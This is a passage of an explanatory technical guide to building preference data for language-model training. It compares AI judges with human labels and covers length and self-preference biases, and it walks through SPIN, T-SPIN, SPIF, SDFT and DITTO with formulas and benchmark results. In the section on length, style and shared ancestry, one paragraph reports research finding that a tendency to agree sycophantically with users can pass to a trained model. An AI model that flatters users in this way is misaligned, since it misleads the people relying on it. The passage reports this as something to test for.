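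### Filtering the pairs

Some filters protect the evaluation. *Olmo 3* removed prompts that overlapped with its test sets. Other filters prevent the trained model from copying something unwanted. Chosen responses written by Qwen may mention that Qwen wrote them, so the Olmo developers filtered chosen responses for statements about the model's identity. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought mistakes there might provide a useful contrast.

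When a program can check a prompt's requirements, it can also be used to check the judge's choices. For *Tulu 3*, the developers generated about 66,000 pairs from prompts with explicit constraints and ran the chosen responses through a checker. Only about 26,000 passed, so roughly 60% of the responses that GPT-4o had rated best broke at least one constraint, although some may still have been the best of the four candidates for their prompt. Training on the 26,000 verified pairs improved the score on an instruction-following test by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the developers kept unverified pairs in the final mix. This fits the idea that a pair can be useful even when the chosen response is flawed.

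### Auditing a sample

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student on 59.7% of pairs on average, and with the students' majority vote on 68.6%. The students agreed with each other on 55–58% of pairs. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement would be 33%.

Another comparison in the same audit shows that averages can hide large errors. A model trained with UltraFeedback won 67.3% of comparisons across three benchmarks when GPT-4 was the judge, and 64.3% when people were. On UltraChat, however, its win rate was 61.0% with GPT-4 as judge and 46.3% with human judges, while on Evol-Instruct the rates were 57.1% and 68.1%. GPT-4's errors ran in opposite directions and largely cancelled out in the average. Claude 3 Sonnet overestimated the UltraChat win rate even more, at 73.5%. Developers should therefore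 report agreement with human judges separately for each kind of task.

An audit can also look for habits that a judge rewards without anyone intending it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) does this for antithesis, the "not this but that" construction, in UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 data and two datasets with human labels. The method records whether each response contains the pattern and fits a model of which response wins:

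$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = a\,(\text{pattern}_A - \text{pattern}_B) + b\,(\log \text{length}_A - \log \text{length}_B)$$

If $a$ is positive, responses with the pattern win more often than others of the same length. The researcher could run the same test for the sentence "I hope this message finds you well". Other differences between the responses could also produce a positive $a$, so a stronger test is to score two versions of one response that differ only in that sentence.

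Even a careful audit of labels can't show what happens once a model has trained on them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with an experiment in which one "gold-standard" judge supplies the labels for training other judges, then evaluates the models those judges helped to train. A developer can do something similar by keeping one trusted judge, ideally the expert, out of training and using it only to test the trained model.

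### Comparing AI labels with human labels

Lee and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether AI labels work as well as human labels for training a model. They had PaLM 2 L label existing pairs of responses, then trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels. They used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family, with reinforcement learning. People then ranked the two trained copies against each other and against the SFT model.

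The two kinds of feedback did about equally well on summarisation and helpful dialogue. But the trained models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and people may prefer longer summaries, so the paper also estimates what the win rates would be if responses were the same length.

| Comparison (win rate of the first) | Summarisation | Summarisation, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
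|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback vs SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback vs SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback vs human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size labeler vs SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring vs SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Direct scoring vs same-size labeler | 60% | 56% | – | – |

Correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage over SFT in summarisation, but AI and human feedback still performed similarly. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the SFT model. Correcting for length widened these differences slightly.

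In the "same-size" experiment, PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels instead of PaLM 2 L. It agreed with people far less often than the larger model, but after the length correction, the models trained with either labeler had the same win rate over SFT. Direct scoring did better than either. In this method, PaLM 2 XS rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability PaLM 2 XS gave each, so a 50% probability each for 7 and 8 would give 7.5 before rescaling. Direct scoring avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the responses of an early version of the model being trained and become less reliable as its responses change.

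Agreement with human labels is thus an imperfect guide to how useful a judge will be, and the only dependable test is to train a model on the judge's labels and have people judge the result. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues compared two sets of labels, which agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the model trained on the second set in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after the length correction. But the reward model trained on that set predicted human preferences less accurately, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%.

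The paper also reports that people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the summarisation dataset. The judge's 78% is slightly higher, but the paper measured it only on pairs where the human labeler was confident, and those are probably easier. Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

These experiments support using AI labels for broad qualities such as helpfulness. The evaluators judged by general criteria, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where one person's view is the standard.

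### Writing and judging need different abilities

If a strong model writes the chosen responses, they have to be better than what the model being trained would write. The strong model's writing habits also matter, because the model being trained can learn anything that consistently separates chosen from rejected responses. A strong model that only judges needs to detect the relevant difference between two responses.

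Judging general chat seems to be the less demanding of the two. *Tulu 3* compares five judges by training a model on each one's labels for the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o, so an open model was nearly as good a judge as a leading commercial one.

The choice of models that write the responses may matter more as the trained model improves. The full Tülu mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers suggest that UltraFeedback helped the larger model less because most of its responses came from weaker models. The mixes also differed in their prompts and judges, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which models wrote the responses.

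The difference between a model's ability to generate answers and its ability to judge them shrinks when checking an answer means working it out. In the audit by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts differed most from people's on coding, maths and logic. An expert then worked out the correct answers, which closely matched the human verdicts. For such tasks, a developer can give the judge a reference answer or replace the judge with a program that checks the result.

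### Applying an individual's or specialist's standard

A judge that hasn't been given the researcher's emails has to guess at her taste, however capable it is. A more capable judge might even do worse than a weaker one if it is better at predicting what most people like.

The agreement figures from Cui and colleagues are consistent with this, since GPT-4 agreed with the majority of their annotators more often than with any one of them. Part of the difference is probably noise in individual verdicts, which a majority vote reduces. But agreement with the majority is the wrong thing to measure for a task with a personal standard.

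Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't correct for a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of email.

An expert can supply the missing standard through a rubric or labelled examples. A rubric covers only what she can put into words, and the results with PaLM 2 show that examples don't always help. She can also label the difficult pairs herself and leave the rest to the judge. Lambert says this split has worked well in recent research. Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Lambert thinks developers rarely need to train a specialised judge unless the task depends on private data.

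### Length, style and shared ancestry

Judges often prefer longer responses, but replacing the judge won't necessarily remove the bias. *Olmo 3* found the same bias in pairs that no judge had labelled, because the chosen response always came from the larger model, which wrote more. The developers limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens (word fragments) for chat and multi-turn conversations. They did not limit it for other tasks, since longer responses can help with reasoning.

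A developer can also reduce the effect during training. *Tulu 3* used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A long response can no longer get a large log-ratio just by having more tokens. In the developers' tests, the best setting scored 57.3 on average, compared with 55.7 before preference training and 55.2 for ordinary DPO. But the change doesn't correct the labels, so if a judge always picks the longer email, training will still reward length.

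Judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one, Skywork, lacked the length bias of the other three. The paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) locates the internal signals behind a judge's position and length biases and switches them off. This requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work for a judge available only through a commercial API.

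Lambert notes that models can also favour their own writing. This bias could have affected UltraFeedback, since GPT-4 scored a pool that included its own responses. A developer can check for it by comparing how often the judge and an expert rank each model first. If the judge ranks models from its own family first much more often than the expert does, the simplest remedies are to remove that family from the pool or choose another judge.

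The same concern applies when the judge and the trained model derive from the same model, since they may miss the same errors. Lu and colleagues found that models gain most from a verifier of a different family, which supports choosing an unrelated judge, although they tested problem-solving rather than preferences. The judge and the trained model can also become related partway through training. In *Olmo 3*, Qwen3 32B wrote chosen responses for DPO and then served as a judge in the reinforcement-learning stage. If it favours its own style, it will reward the trained model for habits learned from those responses.

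*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass to the trained model through pairs on neutral subjects. Filtering by topic would miss these pairs, so the developer has to test the trained model for the tendency.

### Newer recipes

*Olmo 3* used no judge to build the preference pairs for its reasoning model. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The paper explains that too few open models reveal their reasoning to assemble a varied pool. For the general chat model, *Olmo 3* mixed such pairs with GPT-judged ones and found that combining them worked better than using either alone. During the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter chat model's score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 on the MATH benchmark and from 21.8 to 43.3 on length-corrected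 AlpacaEval, while two of its three coding scores fell slightly.

Pairing a single strong model with a single weak one doesn't always work well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average benchmark changes between −1.0% and +1.6% when all the pairs came from two Qwen3 models.

Other developers use the strong model to guide training word by word. In *on-policy distillation*, the trained model writes a response and a stronger "teacher" model evaluates each token $a_t$ in it, given the text so far, $s_t$. The reward is

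$$A_t = \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi$ the trained model's. If the trained model opens an email with a word to which it gives a 50% chance and the teacher 5%, the reward is about −2.3. For a word with a 10% chance under the trained model and 40% under the teacher, it is about +1.4. The developer gets feedback on every token and needs no pairs. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose developers trained several specialist teachers and combined them this way. The teacher and the trained model normally have to divide text into the same tokens, which makes the method easiest within one model family. It also pulls the trained model towards the teacher's own way of writing, which may not be what the expert wants.

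### When no stronger model exists

At the frontier, or in a specialised field where every model does badly, there may be no stronger model to use. Human labels are still an option, and Lambert says leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. A model of the same strength can also be enough. In the helpful-dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model that gave the direct scores was identical to the model being trained at its starting point, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

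A model can produce better outputs when it is given extra information. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model. A judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to write, without the hint, what it would have written with it. The judge needs to recognise known mistakes, which is easier than writing better code.

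A developer can also create pairs in which the better response is known in advance. For *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rewrote prompts to relax one constraint, and a response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original. These pairs significantly improved instruction-following. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains judges in a similar way, by pairing a response that meets a criterion with an altered version that doesn't. It also describes an earlier system, Self-Taught Evaluator, which learns from its own judgements of such pairs but keeps only the judgements that pick the intended response.

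To build pairs this way, the developer has to name the flaw. That is easy for a missed word limit but hard for an email that doesn't sound like the researcher. She may not be able to explain the difference, but she can supply emails she has written.

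## Ranking many expert demonstrations above the model's own outputs

If the researcher has kept thousands of her emails, she can use them as chosen responses without explaining what makes them good. The model she wants to improve writes the rejected responses, and nobody has to judge the pairs. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced, repeats this over several rounds, using new responses from the model each time.

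### The training loop

SPIN starts from a model that a developer has already trained on the demonstrations with SFT. Each round then has four steps:

1. Sample a response from the current model for each prompt in the dataset.
2. Pair it with the demonstration for that prompt, marking the demonstration as chosen and the sample as rejected.
3. Train the model on these pairs, using a copy from the start of the round as the reference model.
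4. Use the newly trained model to write the next round's samples and to serve as its reference model.

Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of round $t$, $y$ the demonstration and $y'$ the model's own response. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

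This is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference model. SPIN differs from ordinary DPO only in where it gets its pairs and in that it replaces the reference model every round.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss differently, from a game between two players. One player learns a score that separates demonstrations from the model's samples. The other changes the model so that its samples score higher, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. The best change has the same known form that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, so the score can be written as a log-ratio, and a single update replaces the two players' separate steps.

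### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that the current model minimises the loss if its responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. Suppose they match, and training then changes the model so that some pair has a margin of 1. The same two responses are equally likely to appear with their roles reversed, which gives a margin of −1. The losses are 0.313 and 1.313, and their average of 0.813 is higher than 0.693, the unchanged model's loss on every pair. The same holds for any other nonzero margin because the loss curve is convex.

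They also prove the converse. If the distributions differ, there is some value of $\beta$ for which the current model does not minimize the loss, so training can still update the model. This assumes the model can match the demonstrations exactly.

The demonstrations therefore set a ceiling, as the paper acknowledges. At best, the researcher gets a model that writes emails the way she does.

The theorem identifies the stopping point but doesn't guarantee that training will get there. If each round reaches the exact minimum of the loss, the next model is

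$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose the researcher opens with her request in 90% of emails and the model does so in 20%. With $\beta = 2$, the model's share rises to 60% after one round, 79% after two and 85% after three. With $\beta = 1$, it reaches 90% in a single round.

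The formula overshoots when $\beta$ is below 1. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for most of their experiment, which would move the log-odds ten times too far and take the share to almost exactly 100%. The next round would swing even further in the opposite direction. Their training didn't do this, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate left the model well short of the minimum. They lowered the learning rate for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ to 5 for the final one. Stability therefore depended on training settings that the theorem doesn't cover.

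### Why the signal fades

Training on each pair raises the demonstration's probability and lowers the sample's. As the model's responses become more like the demonstrations, these two effects increasingly cancel out. If the model reproduces a demonstration word for word, the margin for that pair is always zero, so the pair has no effect on training.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, argue that any model then minimises the loss, and that this makes later rounds unstable. Any model does minimise the loss when the two responses are identical. When they differ but come from the same distribution, the proof above shows that moving away from the current model still increases the loss. In a finite dataset, though, the pushes never cancel exactly, so the model trains on chance differences between the responses.

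*FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas, illustrates how few pairs can be useful. During training, the share of the model's own formulas that exactly matched the dataset rose from 71.4% to 76.1%, and the share that gave the right result rose from 83.9% to 88.3%. In plain SPIN, the model would learn nothing from the exact matches. By the end of training, about 12% of pairs would train the model against a formula that works, and only about 12% would train it against a wrong one. On a test set from outside the training domain, the share of exact matches levelled off at about 69% after four rounds.

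The signal can also disappear because the responses are too easy to tell apart. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw SPIN's gradient norm fall from around 10,000 to around 0.0001, probably because the margins had become very large. Each pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is already below 0.0001 at a margin of 10. Vanishing updates therefore don't show that the model now writes like the expert.

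### The original experiment

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k. They used 50,000 prompts from that dataset and sampled new responses in each of four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which doubled the training set to 100,000. They compared SPIN with a model that had been trained from the same SFT version using DPO on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs judged by GPT-4.

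| Model | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
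| DPO on judged pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | – |

SPIN passed DPO's average in the second round, and its gains then shrank quickly. The new samples mattered, since training longer on the first round's pairs never reached the second round's score. But GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the overall gain, while MMLU fell slightly. Adding DPO after SPIN raised the average again, so a developer who has both kinds of data can use both.

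The paper's examples suggest that some of the TruthfulQA gain came from imitating the dataset's cautious answers. When asked how people in Southampton usually commute, the SFT model gave an exact percentage for each form of transport, probably invented. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about not having current data and gave no figures. After one round of SPIN, the model did the same. After three rounds, however, it answered a similar question about economic growth in Horsham with the disclaimer followed by precise growth forecasts, although the dataset's answer again had none. In this case at least, the model had learned to include a disclaimer better than it had learned to leave out unsupported figures.

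### What the experiment says about needing a stronger model

OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the UltraChat responses, so the comparison with DPO is between using a stronger model to write responses (SPIN) and using one to judge them (DPO). The quality of the Turbo models' responses also set the ceiling in this experiment, and it was well above that of a 7-billion-parameter model at the time.

The claim that SPIN needs no stronger model is therefore true only in a narrower sense. The model had already trained on these responses once, and SPIN improved it further by reusing them, without using a stronger model again.

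Even the narrower claim depends on how much more SFT could improve the model. Chen and colleagues found that another pass over UltraChat200k lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23 and left the maths score slightly worse. Wang and colleagues started from the same SFT model, but further SFT on the full dataset raised its GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25 and its average over ten benchmarks from 38.56 to 42.01. When they reran SPIN with only a quarter of the demonstrations, the average peaked at 41.14 in the third round, still below further SFT, and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. The two SFT results probably differ because of training settings, so a developer should run a well-tuned SFT baseline before crediting an improvement to SPIN.

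### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues propose a variant, T-SPIN, that keeps a third response to each prompt, $y_0$, written by the model before the first round. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y' \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ scales the log-probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term still ranks the demonstration above the model's latest response. The second ranks the latest response above the original one, which gives the model something to learn from even after its responses have become hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. DITTO, which adapts SPIN to a handful of demonstrations, also ranks later versions of the model above earlier ones. The ranking is only right if training has improved the model so far. Where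 a round has made it worse, the second term reinforces the damage.

T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so its loss compares the probabilities of the responses directly. In SPIN, a demonstration can have the higher log-ratio and still be the less likely response. Suppose the model gives the researcher's email a log-probability of −60 and its own draft −40, and training changes these to −57 and −45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.8, so the pair is in the right order under SPIN's loss, but the model is still about 160,000 times as likely to write its own draft. Wang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in nearly half of the examples they checked. Without a reference model, however, nothing offsets the lower probabilities that longer responses tend to have because they contain more tokens.

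T-SPIN's average score rose in every round and reached 43.47 in the fifth, higher than SFT reached with four times as many demonstrations. Almost nine tenths of its gain over the starting model came from two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the starting model scored only 2.76% on it, so part of the gain may come from a skill that a better SFT stage would already have taught. Without the second term, the average reached 41.79, which suggests that both changes to the loss helped.

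Li and colleagues address the runaway margins instead. Their variant, SPIF, sets a fixed target for each response's scaled log-ratio:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - R\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} + R\right)^2$$

A further term keeps the log-ratios small. Once the demonstration's log-ratio reaches $R$ and the sample's reaches $-R$, pushing them further apart increases the loss. The demonstration also has its own target, so the model can't satisfy this loss by making both responses less likely, as it can with DPO.

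The table gives averages over the four benchmarks in their main comparison, after three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN and SFT are practically tied on all three models, and SPIF leads by about 0.7 to 1.9 points. These benchmarks don't include GSM8K or TruthfulQA, where SPIN made most of its original gains. On the same four benchmarks, the model in the original experiment improved by only 1.7 points on average, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear.

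### Bringing the targets closer

Changing the loss doesn't change the demonstrations, which may be very unlike anything the model would write. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) argue in *SGPO* that SPIN's chosen responses are static and off-policy, and that the gap between them and the model's own outputs limits how much the model can improve. The model may also learn superficial differences between the two. In SGPO, the model uses the demonstration to revise its own response, and the revision becomes the chosen response. For the email task, this might be the model's own draft with the pleasantries cut and the request moved to the top.

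The paper reports that SGPO beats DPO by up to 16% on length-corrected AlpacaEval with Qwen2.5 7B, and by up to 6% with Llama 3 8B. But the model first learns to revise from improved responses that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for a small separate dataset. As with SPIN, "self-generated" describes only the final pairs, which depend on a stronger model's earlier contribution.

### Letting the model teach itself from a demonstration

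*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations without building pairs. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), runs the same model in two roles. The "student" is given only the prompt and writes a response. The "teacher" is given the prompt, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way, and it assigns probabilities to each token of the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

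This is on-policy distillation with a demonstration in place of a stronger model. If $c$ is the demonstration and $s_t$ the prompt and the response so far, the implied reward for the token $a_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, c) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the student opens an email with "I hope this message finds you well". With one of the researcher's emails in its prompt, the teacher should assign those words a lower probability, so the reward is negative and the student learns to avoid them. If the demonstration doesn't change the teacher's probabilities, the reward is zero and the student learns nothing. The method therefore relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to an example in its prompt.

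Shenfeld and colleagues checked this ability on a task of choosing the right software tool for a request. Qwen2.5 7B got 42% of examples right on its own and 100% when shown the matching demonstration. The demonstration contained the answer, so the second figure alone could reflect copying. They therefore also read 50 of the teacher's explanations, and judged the reasoning sound in all of them. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. The method tries to address the problem of distant targets by having the student learn from the model's own version of a good answer.

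SDFT's gains over SFT increased with model size. On a set of science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but beat it by four points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with the 14-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning. This is plausible, but they compared only three sizes from one family on one task and did not vary in-context learning separately from size.

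SDFT was most useful when the demonstrations lacked something the model already did well. In one experiment, the medical dataset gave answers without reasoning. SFT on this data cut the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons before it answers, from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept the responses nearly as long. In the tool task, training on a fixed set of the teacher's responses also beat ordinary SFT but did worse than full SDFT, so part of the benefit came from correcting the student's own text.

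Other researchers have given the teacher different kinds of help. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes one method that shows the teacher the correct answer to a maths problem and another that shows it feedback such as error messages. In both, the teacher also limits what the student can learn. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the objective favours matching the teacher completely. It calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice", meaning that learning the new task comes ahead of keeping old behaviour.

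The student can also pick up phrases that only make sense for the teacher, such as "Following the example...". Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. They had less success with large changes in how a model writes, such as training a model that answers directly to reason first. They compared SDFT with SFT and several other methods, but not with SPIN, so it isn't clear whether SDFT or SPIN makes better use of the same demonstrations. For the email task, the researcher can test SDFT's main requirement before training by showing the model one of her emails and checking whether its own draft moves towards her style without copying her sentences.

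## Working from a handful of demonstrations

The original SPIN experiment used 50,000 demonstrations, but the researcher may have only a few emails that show how she writes to her advisor. A model trained with SFT on so few examples easily overfits, memorising their wording and learning little that carries over to new emails. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization) for people who can supply fewer than ten demonstrations. Like SPIN, it ranks each demonstration above the model's own responses. It also ranks newer versions of the model above older ones, and it keeps the reference model fixed.

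### How DITTO builds its pairs

In their main experiment, Shaikh and colleagues used seven demonstrations per author. Training went as follows:

1. Train the model briefly on the demonstrations with SFT, and keep a copy of the result as the reference model.
2. Sample ten responses from the current model for each demonstration's prompt, and add them to any from earlier rounds.
3. Run ten steps of DPO on batches of about 24 pairs.
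4. Return to step 2, and stop after 40 DPO steps in total.

The SFT stage ends when the loss on a batch nears 1.0. The model then gives a probability of about 37% to a typical next token in a demonstration, so it has moved towards the author's style without memorising the texts.

The DPO batches have a fixed mix:

| Share of batch | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Demonstration | Written by the current version |
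| 20% | Demonstration | Written by an earlier version |
| 10% | Written by a later version | Written by an earlier version |

In each of four rounds, the model writes 10 responses to each of 7 prompts, for a total of 280. Ranking each response below the demonstration for its prompt gives 280 pairs. Pairing responses to the same prompt from different rounds gives another 4,200, since each prompt has six ways to choose two rounds and 100 ways to take one response from each. Training draws only about 960 times from these 4,480 pairs.

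The amount of expert writing is fixed, even though the paper describes the supply of comparisons as unbounded because the model can always write more responses. A demonstration is the chosen response in about 90% of the comparisons drawn, so each of the seven demonstrations appears more than 120 times.

The pairs with older responses are meant to limit overfitting. If training only pushed down the latest responses, the model could go back to producing responses like those from earlier rounds. The pairs between versions also add preferred responses beyond the same seven texts. Some of these pairs were probably ranked in the wrong order, though, since performance fell by 3.4% in the second round before rising.

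### The derivation and the lemma

Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO from imitation learning, in which a system infers what an expert is trying to achieve from examples of the expert's behaviour. One player fits a reward $r$ to comparisons, and the other finds the best policy for that reward:

$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \quad \text{where } \pi \text{ maximises } \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

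The dataset $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ pairs responses from two sources and marks the response from the source with the higher average reward as chosen. Applying the substitution used to derive DPO gives the DPO loss on these pairs. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the comparisons depend on the model and change as it trains.

Some pairs can be wrong even when the demonstrations score higher on average. Suppose the researcher would score her emails one point above the model's drafts on average. If every gap were 1, the loss would be 0.313. If half the gaps were 3 and half were −1, the average loss would be 0.681. The paper shows that the average loss over individual pairs is always at least as high as the loss computed from the average scores.

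A developer can also keep the two players separate and train an explicit reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) does this with a full dataset, ranking UltraChat's demonstrations above the model's latest outputs in each round. On RewardBench, its reward model picked the preferred response more often than the log-ratios of a SPIN-trained model did. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field's mathematics, includes the same comparison. This approach suits a developer who wants to continue with reinforcement learning.

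Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can produce a model better than its demonstrator. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the trained model, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises $J$, and $\mathcal{D}_E$ the demonstrations. Their lemma guarantees that the model earns a higher average reward than the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r] \; > \; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{\pi} \,\|\, \pi^*) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

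The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrations leave room for improvement and the trained model ends up closer to the best policy than to the reference model.

This result is weaker than it looks, because every step of the proof also works in reverse, so its condition just restates its conclusion. The result applies to a model trained by any method, including SFT, and gives no reason to expect DITTO in particular to meet the condition.

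The lemma also needs imperfect demonstrations. Elsewhere, the paper defines the expert as someone whose responses earn the highest possible average reward. That definition justifies ranking the expert's responses above everything the model writes, but it also means no model can surpass the expert. If the researcher's emails fall short of her own standard, a model could in principle do better, but some of its training pairs would then reward her mistakes.

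### Results for 20 authors

The benchmark covers ten authors from CMCC, a collection of student writing on controversial topics, and ten from CCAT, a collection of news articles. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct for each author. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a genuine text by the author and chose the more similar one. The table shows how often each method won, averaged over its comparisons with the other six. "With examples" means the prompt included the author's seven demonstrations.

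| Method | CMCC | CCAT | Average | DITTO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.89% | 19.35% | 25.6% | 51.5 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 63.89% | 53.70% | 58.8% | 18.3 |
| Mistral, no examples | 27.33% | 18.06% | 22.7% | 54.4 |
| Mistral, with examples | 46.89% | 40.37% | 43.6% | 33.5 |
| SPIN | 51.56% | 62.13% | 56.8% | 20.2 |
| SFT | 56.78% | 73.89% | 65.3% | 11.8 |
| DITTO | 71.67% | 82.50% | 77.1% | – |

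The paper puts DITTO's lead over SPIN at 20.2 points in the introduction but 9.3 in the results section. The win rates support 20.2. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, repeats the abstract's average improvement of 19%. This average is in percentage points and combines a modest lead over SFT with a much larger one over prompting the same model. None of these leads shows how often DITTO would beat SFT in a direct comparison, because each win rate also includes comparisons with easier opponents.

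DITTO was more consistent across authors than SFT. On CMCC, SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. But DITTO performed best for only five of the ten CMCC authors, and GPT-4 with examples performed best for three. The difference between DITTO and GPT-4 with examples on CMCC was not statistically significant. For emails and blog posts, putting seven examples in a strong model's prompt was therefore a serious alternative to training a small model.

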